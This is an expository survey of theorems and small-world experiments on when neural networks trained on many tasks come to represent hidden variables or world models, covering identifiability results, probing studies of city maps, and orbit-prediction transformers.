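### Separating the variables from their mixtures

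An analyst without labels for temperature and humidity may still want to know which directions in h carry them. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the best-fitting heads on a representation make exactly the same predictions as the best-fitting heads on any invertible linear mixture of it. The quality of the fit therefore can't identify these directions, and distinguishing a from a + b requires a further assumption.

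In *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that the hidden variables are statistically independent and non-Gaussian, and that there are as many tasks as hidden variables. They also require the components of h to be statistically independent. Under these conditions, h equals z up to order and scale, so each component of h is one hidden variable multiplied by a constant.

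For example, let a and b be independent coin flips, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. If a + b is 2 or −2, then a − b must be 0, so a + b and a − b are dependent and the requirement excludes the mixture (a + b, a − b). If a and b were instead independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, a + b and a − b would also be independent, so both the mixture and the original variables would satisfy the requirement.

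Ordinary training doesn't impose independence, so Ahuja and colleagues approximated it by applying linear independent component analysis after training. This method searches for the linear mixture whose components are most nearly independent. In their experiments, it could recover the hidden variables even with fewer tasks than variables. They also proved that a single task can be enough, but only with much stronger restrictions on how the variables are distributed and on the set of functions available to the learner. Independence is a demanding assumption because real variables can be related, as when speed on real roads goes up with the number of lanes.

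Lachapelle and colleagues instead assumed sparse tasks, meaning that each task depends on only a few of the hidden variables and different tasks depend on different ones. Each head may use no more components of h than the number of hidden variables its task depends on. If a task depends only on a, a head on (a, b) needs one component, but a head on (a + b, a − b) needs both, since a is half their sum. The second representation therefore exceeds the limit. With infinitely many sparse tasks, any representation that fits the tasks perfectly within the limit equals z up to the order and scale of its components. This holds even if the hidden variables depend on each other and the input contains details that z leaves out.

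The weights also have to vary from task to task. If every task that used a and b depended on them only through a + b, a network could store the sum in one component and stay within its limit. The theorem therefore requires that the weights of tasks with the same variables don't concentrate on a smaller subspace. A finite list of possible weight vectors doesn't satisfy this condition.

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) showed that about thirty identification results, including this one, follow from the same principle. A learner can isolate a group of variables if some known property of the group stays the same across several datasets. With sparse tasks, the property is that several tasks use the same variables. So if two variables always appear in the same tasks, the learner can separate the pair from the other variables,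 but not the two from each other.

Chen and colleagues report that earlier methods based on sparse tasks used more than 100,000 tasks in their experiments. Chen and colleagues' method instead assumes that in each task some hidden variables determine the answer while others are consequences of it, and that this division changes between tasks. They freeze the trained representation and use these changes to work out the matrix A. This takes far fewer tasks, but it depends on assumptions about Gaussian distributions and linear relations.

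Reading out a new fact can take fewer labelled examples when the features are separated. Lachapelle and colleagues simulated a target that depended on 5% of the features and fitted it by linear regression with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. With very few labelled examples, the regression worked better on the separated features than on a linear mixture of them. With many examples, the difference disappeared.

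### Confidence as a measure of distance

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* that a network's confidence in its yes-or-no answers can determine the hidden variables, even though such an answer seems to carry much less information than a number.

In their setting, z is a point in k-dimensional space. The network receives r observations of z, each made by adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, then applying a fixed function f to the noisy point. The function can be highly nonlinear, like the relation between a position in a room and the image a camera takes from there, but it must never turn two different points into the same observation. Task i is to decide on which side of a boundary z lies. The answer is yes if c_i·z > b_i, where c_i is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary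 (its normal) and b_i is an offset. For each task, the network outputs a confidence ŷ_i between 0 and 1 that the answer is yes.

The theorem has three conditions. Each confidence must equal the true probability of yes given the observations. The noise σ must be greater than zero. Finally, the normals must span the whole space, which takes at least k tasks. The network's internal state must then contain μ, the average of the noisy points before f transformed them. This average is the maximum likelihood estimate of z. The formula for it is

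μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(s·Φ⁻¹(ŷ) + b), with s = σ/√r.

The rows of C are the normals, and b is the list of offsets. Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

The proof treats each confidence as a measurement of distance. After r observations, z has a Gaussian distribution centred on μ, with standard deviation s in every direction. Let q_i = c_i·μ − b_i be the signed distance from μ to boundary i, negative on the "no" side. The correct confidence is the probability that z is on the "yes" side. Because the standard deviation is the same in every direction, this probability is Φ(q_i/s). Φ is strictly increasing, so each confidence corresponds to exactly one distance, q_i = s·Φ⁻¹(ŷ_i).

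Each distance gives a linear equation, c_i·μ = q_i + b_i. If the normals span the space, the equations have a single solution, which the formula computes by least squares. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to locating a phone from its distances to several masts. The function f neither loses nor adds information about the noisy points, so the correct confidences are the same as if the network had seen those points directly.

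A linear probe can usually recover μ from the hidden state. Many networks compute a confidence by passing a score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is almost identical to Φ after rescaling, with sigmoid(u) ≈ Φ(0.589u). The distance is therefore about 0.589·s times the score, and the score is a linear function of the hidden state. If there are many more tasks than dimensions and the boundaries have random directions, the directions that carry different coordinates of μ are also nearly at right angles.

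### From two confidences to a position

Suppose that z has two coordinates and that the two boundaries pass through the origin, with normals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Let the noise scale s be 0.1, as it would be after four observations with σ = 0.2. The network gives a confidence of 0.977 on task 1 and 0.159 on task 2. Since Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.159) ≈ −1, the distances are 0.2 and −0.1, and the equations are

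(μ₁ + μ₂)/√2 = 0.2 and (μ₁ − μ₂)/√2 = −0.1.

Adding them gives μ₁ = 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.071, and subtracting them gives μ₂ = 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212. These are the coordinates of the network's estimate of the position, although neither was the target of any task.

An observer can work out the position from both confidences together but not from either one alone, so the position is a joint fact. For example, a confidence of 0.977 on task 1 fits every point on a line 0.2 from the boundary, including (0.283, 0) and (0, 0.283).

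If the observer sees only the decisions, "yes" on task 1 and "no" on task 2, they can infer that μ₁ + μ₂ is positive and μ₁ − μ₂ is negative, which means that μ₂ is larger than the absolute value of μ₁. This region is a quarter of the plane, and it contains (0, 5) and (−3, 4) as well as the actual estimate. More decisions would narrow the region but not to a point, since even 24 boundaries divide the plane into at most 301 regions. The network still computes the confidences before rounding them to decisions, so the position is now an intermediate fact, present inside the network but not recoverable from its outputs.

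The theorem is weaker than the phrase "must contain" suggests. It doesn't prove that a network answers its tasks from one common estimate, although the networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained did develop one. The proof relies on the state determining the output confidences and the confidences determining μ. If each task had a separate network, with nothing shared between them, their combined states would also contain μ, even if no single network represented the position. The theorem also doesn't prove that the state holds anything about z that the exact confidences don't.

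### When a shared representation is the simplest solution

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) ask in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* why a network would compute the hidden variables once and reuse them instead of solving each task separately. They answer that networks tend to prefer simple solutions, and that with enough tasks the shared solution is simpler.

The theorems assume that the inputs and the hidden variables are lists of bits, each 1 or −1, and that the input determines the hidden variables and vice versa. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest product. For example, the XOR of a and b is the product ab, which has degree 2, and the majority vote of three bits is (a + b + c − abc)/2, which has degree 3. A flat solution computes each answer directly from the input, and its complexity is the total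 degree of those functions. A shared solution first computes h and then applies a head for each task, and its complexity is the degree of h, summed over its components, plus the degrees of the heads.

Zhang and colleagues proved that for a single task, the flat solution, which computes the answer directly from the input, never has a higher total degree than the shared solution, which first computes the hidden variables h. Computing all the hidden variables is wasteful if only one answer depends on them. With many tasks, the network computes h once and reuses it. Suppose there are three hidden variables and computing each from the input takes degree 3, so h adds 9 to the total. Each of T tasks is a different weighted sum of the hidden variables, which takes degree 3 from the input but degree 1 from h. The total degree is then 3T for the flat solution and 9 + T for the shared one, so the shared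 solution has the lower total when there are at least five tasks.

| Tasks | Flat solution | Shared solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 100 | 300 | 109 |

In general, the saving is at least the sum of the reductions in degree for the individual tasks, minus k².

This favours some shared representation, but not necessarily the true hidden variables. Suppose the hidden bits are a and b, and a network represents a and c instead, where c = ab. The network loses no information, since b = ac. The task "report b" now has degree 2 instead of 1, and "report ab" has degree 1 instead of 2. If the two tasks are equally common, their average degree is the same under both representations. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that if tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions of z, the average degree is the same under every representation that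 preserves the information.

The true variables give a lower total degree across the heads when simple tasks are more common. If 60 of 100 tasks are to compute b and 40 are to compute ab, the total is 60 + 80 = 140 with the true variables and 120 + 40 = 160 with the alternative. In the main theorem, each task has a randomly drawn maximum degree, with every value from 1 to k possible, and is then a random function within that limit. As the number of tasks grows without bound, the solution with the lowest total degree that gets every answer right has h equal to z, up to the order and sign of the bits.

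The proof needs some tasks of degree 1, which Zhang and colleagues describe as tasks where hidden variables are also outputs. This makes the theorem less relevant to facts that don't appear in any output. Zhang and colleagues note that degree-1 tasks can be exponentially rare when k is large, and conjecture that the proof could work without them in many settings.

The result also depends on the architecture, because functions that are simple for one network to represent can be complex for another. Zhang and colleagues proved that some architectures would favour a scrambled version of the hidden variables. They illustrated the effect of architecture with ReLU networks, which can fit a curve such as x³ closely within the training range but predict it poorly outside that range. Replacing half of the ReLU functions in each layer with x or x² made the predictions outside the range much more accurate.

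Flat and shared solutions can agree on all the training data and differ on other inputs. In another theorem, the training data includes only inputs where at most a certain number of the hidden bits are −1, while the test data includes all inputs. The task is a parity that is much simpler to compute from the hidden variables than from the input. A solution that uses the true hidden variables makes no errors on the test inputs, while the simplest flat solution has a squared error above 1, which is worse than always answering 0.

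Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that several kinds of network tend to learn low-degree functions. But their theorem describes the solution with the lowest possible total degree, and they don't prove that gradient descent finds it.

### Recovering an agent's model of its environment from its choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents. The agent chooses its actions according to the goal it is given, so the goal plays the role of a head. The facts here are the probabilities p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Together they make up a world model, as planning research uses the term, because they are enough to simulate the environment.

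The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth D is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to depth D, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its choices then determine each p with an error of at most

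√(2p(1 − p)/((D − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof is a procedure that an outsider could carry out. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, and the outsider wants to know the probability p that pushing a certain door gets it into the room. The outsider offers the robot a choice between two goals. One is to turn left, then push the door on 100 separate occasions and get in at most c times. The other is to turn right, then do the same but get in more than c times. The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so a competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. Its first turn shows which goal it picked.

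The outsider repeats the offer with increasing values of c. At first the robot turns right, because it is likely to get in more than a few times. It switches to the left when c reaches the median number of successes. If p is 0.3, this happens at c = 30, and the procedure estimates p as (30 − ½)/100 = 0.295.

A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.2, it may choose a goal whose probability is up to a fifth lower than that of the better one. It could then switch anywhere from c = 29 to c = 31, which gives estimates between 0.285 and 0.305. The theorem's general bound is looser, allowing an error of about 0.051 for these goals, which have depth 201.

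Each choice reveals only a comparison, such as whether getting in more than 20 times is more likely than not. The probability is a joint fact because it follows from many choices together. The outsider can infer it without access to the network's weights or activations.

The result does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals for the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely it is. It will push a door rather than knock whether the chances of success are 90% and 60% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect short-sighted agent place no limits on p. Any choices it makes would also be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effect, and in that environment p could have any value from 0 to 1. Longer goals avoid this problem because repeated attempts turn a probability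 into a count, which the outsider can compare with a threshold.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171, for agents with 500 steps and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. However, the agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can recover a model but not whether an agent without a built-in one would form it.

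The theorem does not guarantee that an agent accurately knows the probabilities of rare events. Even for a perfect agent and goals of depth 201, the permitted error for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.003, three times the probability. The theorem also does not guarantee knowledge of causal direction, because if two parts of the state change in the same step, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which one influences the other. The procedure can miss knowledge the agent does have, for example if the agent has a good model but plans badly.

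Richens and colleagues infer that the world model must be present in the network's activations, since these determine its choices. That is true of the activations for many goals taken together, but the activations for any one goal only have to determine the choice for that goal. The probability p could be implicit in the weights and never appear as a number in any layer, so a probe on a single hidden state might not find it. Vafidis and colleagues' theorem is stronger in this respect, because the network computes all the confidences from the same state. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

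Because the agent sees the whole state, the theorem is about how the environment changes, not about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

### Which failures break which theorem

Real networks make mistakes, and engineers choose tasks for their usefulness, so the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. The table shows what happens to four of the results when a condition fails.

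| Result | Imperfect answers | No noise | Too few tasks | No task depends on the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Errors grow if heads are nearly parallel | Still holds | Fails with fewer than k independent heads | Fails for that variable |
| Vafidis and colleagues | Independent errors average out, shared ones don't | Fails | Fails with fewer than k independent boundaries | Fails for that variable |
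| Zhang and colleagues | Not covered | Still holds | Separate solutions may be cheaper | Fails for that variable |
| Richens and colleagues | Holds for any δ below 1, with a larger error | Still holds | Fails if all goals concern only the next step | Fails for untested transitions |

Errors in the answers cause the largest errors in the recovered hidden variables when tasks are nearly alike. Suppose the answer to one task is a and the answer to another is a + 0.01b. The hidden variable b is then 100 times the difference between the answers, so an error of 0.001 in one answer becomes an error of 0.1 in b. This is the same weakest direction that appears in the task diversity condition.

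Vafidis and colleagues show that if the errors in the confidences are independent and average zero, the error in the estimated position shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Errors matter more when the confidence is near 0 or 1, because Φ⁻¹ magnifies them. For example, reporting 0.99999 instead of 0.9999 changes the implied distance from 3.7 to 4.3 noise scales.

Adding more tasks doesn't average out overconfidence. If a network's confidences imply distances that are all 1.5 times too large, the formula moves the point in the worked example from (0.071, 0.212) to (0.106, 0.318). But a linear probe trained on true positions would learn the right scale, so the position can still be decoded.

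Only Vafidis and colleagues' theorem needs noise. Without it, every correct confidence is exactly 0 or 1 and contains no information about distance from a boundary. Very little noise is almost as bad. If the noise scale in the example were 0.01, a point 0.2 from a boundary would be twenty standard deviations away, and the correct confidence would differ from 1 by about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. A computer would normally round that confidence to 1. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't have this problem because its numerical answers already contain the size of the hidden quantity. In Richens and colleagues' setting, certain and impossible outcomes are the easiest case, and the procedure's error bound for them is zero.

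Vafidis and colleagues extend the proof to non-Gaussian noise, as long as confidence always rises with distance. But the noise has to enter before the function f. They compare f to crumpling a sheet of paper. A small push can move a point on the crumpled ball to a part of the sheet that is far away once the paper is flat, so noise added after f can make distant positions look the same. The formula also assumes that the network has no prior information about z. If prior information limits z to a certain box, the correct confidences near the walls are different.

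Tasks whose boundaries are parallel to each other count as one task. The sparse-task theorem and the main theorem of Zhang and colleagues give guarantees only in the limit of infinitely many tasks, so they don't establish how many tasks a real network would need.

As in learning theory, the theorems don't guarantee that a network will represent a hidden variable that has no effect on any task. In Vafidis and colleagues' formula, such a variable gives C a column of zeros, so CᵀC has no inverse.

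## Experiments with small networks whose hidden world is known

Theorems describe networks that solve their tasks perfectly or nearly so, so experiments are needed to find out what trained networks represent. The experimenter has to know the hidden variables, and nobody has a complete list of those behind photographs or ordinary text. Several research groups have therefore built small artificial worlds, such as points on a plane, a map of cities or planets orbiting a star. The experimenter chooses the hidden variables, calculates the answers to a set of tasks from them, and trains a network on those tasks without giving it the variables. Then a probe, usually linear, tests whether the variables can be recovered from the hidden layer. The experimenter can also change either the world or the tasks while keeping the other fixed.

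A successful probe means little if the input already contains the variables in a simple form, which can be easy to miss. Li and colleagues give the example of a system whose n variables change over time according to a fixed rule. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity usually contain a smoothly distorted copy of the system's whole state. A network that reads a long enough sequence of measurements therefore receives the state in its input. As a control, one can apply a random transformation to the input and train the same probe on the result. If the probe succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence that the network learned the variables.

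### A second output that improves the first

*Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (Caruana and de Sa, 1996) describes an early experiment with this design. The hidden variables were two random numbers, A and B, each between −5 and 5. The network received each number as a ten-digit binary code and had to output A + B, squeezed by a sigmoid into the range from 0 to 1. It had 16 hidden units and only 50 training examples. Over 50 trials, the average test error was 0.0648. When the network also had to output A − B, squeezed in the same way, the average error on A + B fell to 0.0631. The improvement is only about 2.5% but is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013).

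The two targets are uncorrelated, so the second can't help simply by resembling the first. When Caruana and de Sa supplied A − B as an extra input instead of an extra output, the error was 0.0647, almost the same as without it. They say A − B helps as an output because both targets require the network to decode A and B from their binary codes, so training on A − B improves the decoding that A + B needs. A and B are joint facts because the two outputs together determine them.

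This evidence is indirect, because Caruana and de Sa compared errors and did not examine the hidden layer. The network might have learned better weights for the digits without computing A and B separately. A linear probe would not have shown whether it computed them, because a number in ordinary binary code is a weighted sum of its digits, so the probe could have read A from the raw input.

They also tested noisy copies of A and B as extra features. With little noise, the copies were more useful as inputs, because the network could use them and skip the decoding. With more noise, they were more useful as outputs. As inputs, they passed their noise on to the prediction and eventually made it worse than having no extra features. When the copies were outputs, the network learned the average relation between the codes and the numbers from them, and didn't need them to make predictions.

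### How many tasks a network needs

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) later examined the hidden layer of feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass. They found that learning several tasks produces what neuroscientists call an abstract representation, in which each hidden variable shifts the activations in its own direction, regardless of the other variables' values. A linear rule learned in one part of the world therefore also works elsewhere. Abstract representations appeared whether the networks learned from correct answers or from rewards, and made it possible to learn new tasks from a few examples.

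Vafidis and colleagues extended this to networks that collect evidence over time, which let them test their theorem on confidence and distance. They used the same tasks and noisy observations as in the theorem. The hidden point had D coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5. A fixed neural network with random weights scrambled each observation, and the trained network answered all the tasks at once after 20 observations. They used simple recurrent networks, which update one hidden state as each observation arrives; LSTMs, which add gates that control what the state keeps; and one-layer transformers based on GPT-2.

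For D = 2, the possible points form a square. Vafidis and colleagues trained a linear probe on points from three quarters of the square and tested it on the remaining quarter, where a probe that had only fitted a curved or broken map would fail. For the recurrent networks, the probe explained a median share of the variance in the true coordinates (r²) of 0.96, compared with 0.97 when its training data covered all four quarters. The noise alone limits r² to about 0.976, because averaging 20 observations leaves an error variance of 0.04/20 = 0.002, compared with a variance of 1/12 in each coordinate. The networks' estimates of position were therefore close to the best possible, although no task required them to output it.

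The theorem requires at least as many tasks as hidden variables, and the experiments showed the same threshold. Probes did badly when there were fewer tasks than the number of coordinates, D, and improved once the numbers were equal. Transformers were almost perfect from that point on, while recurrent networks improved more gradually when D was large. Transformers also stored different coordinates in nearly perpendicular directions as soon as there were D tasks, whereas recurrent networks needed many more tasks to do so. With plenty of tasks, however, recurrent networks recovered the position slightly better than transformers, and LSTMs did best. Vafidis and colleagues attribute this to the task, on which keeping a running average helps.

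Two further tests agree with the theory. In the first, a recurrent network did not develop a two-dimensional map when its observations had no noise, as expected if the map depends on graded confidence. More noise in training improved the map. Networks trained on three tasks with extra noise matched networks trained on twelve tasks with less, although their yes-or-no answers in training were less accurate. In the second test, the two coordinates were correlated, so the network rarely saw some parts of the square. The probe still worked well at a correlation of 0.97 but failed at 1, where the two coordinates are always equal and therefore cannot be distinguished by any task.

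One variation gives more reason to doubt that these results apply to language models, which usually answer one question at a time. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks, with a cue naming the one to answer each time. One task was to compare the two coordinates, and the other was to decide whether their sum was positive. The network learned a separate one-dimensional track for each task, in different regions of its hidden state, and the position could not be decoded. Each task needed only one number, the difference or the sum, and the network never had to keep both.

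### A map built from questions about cities

A network can form a shared map even when it answers one question at a time. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) built a world from the positions of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants on a flat map. Each city had a random identification number, and the seven tasks were about the map's geometry.

| Task | Question | Answer |
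|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | A number |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | A number |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Degrees |
| Compass | In which direction does one city lie from another? | One of eight directions |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of a group of others? | True or false |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline of a group of cities? | A number |
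| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? | True or false |

Park trained six-layer transformers to predict such questions and answers character by character, as in "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The training data contained no coordinates, and the cities' random ID numbers carried no information about their locations. Each task had a million examples. In the distance task, each city appeared about 400 times, but the examples covered less than 8% of all pairs. To answer questions about the other pairs, a network must somehow combine what it has learned about each city.

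A linear probe trained on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of others with an R² close to 1, even from networks trained on a single task. The only exception was crossing, which no network learned when trained on it alone. So in this world, the coordinates can be decoded without training on many tasks, because most tasks already depend on both coordinates, unlike the two cued tasks of Vafidis and colleagues. For instance, a full set of distances fixes the map up to shifting, turning and mirroring it. Angles do not fix its scale either, and triangle areas also allow it to be stretched in one direction and squeezed in another. A linear probe trained on true coordinates can undo all these changes.

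Training on more tasks instead made the representations more alike. After training on a single task, the cities formed threads for distance, a sheet for angle and separate fragments for compass directions. Park compared networks with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, one calculates how similar the activations for every pair of cities are, which gives a table K for one network and L for the other. After centring both tables, CKA is

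CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The result is between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if the two arrangements of cities differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale.

CKA was as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks, but above 0.84 for every combination of networks trained on two tasks each. Those with no task in common averaged about 0.85 in the later layers, and a third task raised this little further. Random starting weights also made less difference when a network learned two tasks.

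Park presents this as partial evidence for the "multitask scaling hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 to explain why different AI models develop similar representations. The hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. For a growing list of tasks this is nearly true by definition, since a representation that works for ten tasks also works for the first two. But networks trained on separate lists may not end up alike, because each list could favour a different arrangement. Park's comparison of networks without common tasks is informative because it tests the stronger claim that such networks do end up alike, although only for one architecture.

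However, the greater similarity could come partly from more varied data, not just from having more tasks. Every network trained on 42 million examples, counting repeats, but a one-task network trained on the same million 42 times, while a two-task network trained on two million different examples 21 times each.

For the crossing task, the benefit of shared training is harder to explain by the amount of data. A network trained only on crossing stayed near chance accuracy, and the probe found no coordinates in it. When any one of the other tasks was added, the network learned crossing. Park suggests that the easier task provides the coordinates that crossing needs, a mechanism Caruana called eavesdropping.

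A network trained on all seven tasks had a recognisable world map along the directions in which its activations varied most. Someone could have found this map without labelled coordinates, whereas the maps in some of the one-task networks became visible only with a probe. Park showed that the coordinates can be decoded, but did not alter the map to see whether the answers changed. The network probably uses the coordinates, but the experiment does not prove it.

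### Adding new cities to the map

If all seven tasks use one map, then a network that learns a new city's location from one task should also perform the other six with that city. To test this, Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called the region Atlantis, and continued training the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of one task that included these cities. Park kept some of the original examples in the training data so that the network would not forget them.

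After learning about Atlantis through angles, the network did much better on the other tasks about it, but after learning through distances, it could answer only distance questions. Networks trained only on distance had also been the least similar to the other one-task networks. More generally, the similarity between two one-task networks partly predicted how well learning transferred between their tasks in the seven-task network.

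Park then trained the network on Atlantis with every pair of tasks. Pairs that included distance often did worse than the better of their two tasks alone, so the distance questions interfered with learning from the other task. A probe trained on real cities located the Atlantis cities fairly well after the network trained on pairs without distance. Its errors were nearly ten times larger for pairs with distance, because the network had stored the new cities where the probe could not read them.

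A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other region, so the location of Atlantis was not the cause. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same problem with distance. Park doesn't know why distance behaves this way, and the link with dissimilar one-task networks is only a correlation.

A probe that reads out unreported facts in thousands of familiar cases can fail on cases the network learned later, even though the network answers some questions about them correctly. Using a common representation to answer questions also doesn't guarantee that new training will update it for every task.

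### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In these experiments, the tasks depended directly on the variables that the researchers looked for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a case where good predictions don't require the variables of interest. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' orbits well by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between planet and sun that is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this force law.

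A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted the next position of each planet with an R² above 0.9999. It was then fine-tuned to output the force on the planets of our own solar system, using the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

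Vafa and colleagues' tests largely avoid the objection that the network could not have known the planets' masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its motion around a much heavier sun, so its orbit contains practically no information about that mass. In the first test, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass. In the second, they included two correct forces from each test orbit in the training data. The masses are constant within an orbit, so the force varies only with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was again wrong.

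Their main method, the "inductive bias probe", generalises this idea. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, and the rule a network learns reflects its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should have given similar answers for solar systems in similar states. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

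Vafa and colleagues found a related pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When such a network was fine-tuned to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. In further tests, networks gave more similar answers for two boards with the same legal moves than for two boards with different legal moves. This is what one would expect if training mainly taught the networks the differences between boards that affect the next move.

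But the Othello networks had learned a good deal about the board. After pretraining on moves, a transformer learned to judge with 95.6% accuracy which player had more tiles, compared with 75.4% for the same network starting from random weights. Li and colleagues interpret earlier studies of Othello in a similar way. Those studies found that the network represented the board internally but also used various unreliable shortcuts. A network can have a partial model of its world and use it only some of the time.

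The inductive bias probe is also limited because it tests what a network learns when further training changes its weights. A network can do poorly after fine-tuning even if it originally represented the right variables. In Park's Atlantis experiment, for example, the seven-task network had an accurate map but did not use it properly when fine-tuned on distances. The orbit network's poor results do show that its knowledge of orbits was of little help in learning about forces, which matters to anyone who wants to adapt such a network to new tasks.

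### Forces or ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the form of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Every token starts as a random list of numbers, so at first the network can't tell which intervals are close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's tokens with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit looked like four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out accurate distances, and the force depends on distance.

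They also studied a point that moves back and forth along a line. Doubling the number of intervals multiplied the unexplained variance, 1 − R², by about 2.5, while doubling the amount of data divided it by about 2.2. Dividing the line more finely therefore requires at least proportionally more data for the tokens to form a good map.

The alternative to tokens is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty to small errors that build up when a network predicts an orbit from its own earlier predictions, sometimes until the predicted planet falls into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With this change, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens.

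Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely. When it could use the last 100 positions, a probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the measurements of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes, with an R² of about 0.998. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They called the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

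The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Both networks had learned correct facts about the orbits that were not among their targets, and which facts they learned depended on how much of the past their input covered. Someone who probed the Keplerian network only for forces might have concluded that it had no precise model of its world.

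The Newtonian result is less surprising than it may seem. Let r_t be the planet's position at step t, and let Δt be the time between steps. For short steps, the planet's acceleration is approximately

(r_{t+1} − 2r_t + r_{t−1}) / Δt².

A network that receives r_t and r_{t−1} and must output r_{t+1} is very close to computing the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The force is only weakly emergent in Li and colleagues' terms, because the output nearly contains it.

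Liu and colleagues also used simpler data. All their planets orbited a star of the same mass, while the original experiment's stars varied in mass by up to a factor of ten. A network limited to two positions can't infer the star's mass, so it could not have predicted the original orbits accurately. Liu and colleagues tested for forces with linear probes, not with the fine-tuning tests that the original network had failed. Their work shows that a transformer can represent forces under the right conditions, and that the choice of input had made this harder. It doesn't show that the resulting network would apply Newton's law to a new problem.

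### What small worlds can show about large models

Small worlds are well suited to testing general claims. One network that predicts orbits almost perfectly without learning to use forces refutes the claim that good prediction always leads to the underlying law. Park's networks show that a transformer can build a map from answers that contain no coordinates. These results don't establish how often either outcome occurs in models trained on ordinary text.

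In the experiments of Park and of Vafidis and colleagues, every task depends on the same few coordinates, which the researchers chose in advance. But sentences in ordinary text depend on an enormous number of facts, and most sentences depend on any given fact only slightly or not at all. Nobody knows how many hidden variables underlie ordinary text, so one can't check whether there are enough tasks to determine them.

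It is also harder to tell where a fact in a language model came from. Park could be certain that the input didn't contain the cities' locations. Ordinary text contains a lot of geography, and Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already give a rough linear map of some facts about the world. When a probe finds the coordinates of cities in a language model, the model may have derived them from scattered statements, or it may have kept a pattern already present in those counts.

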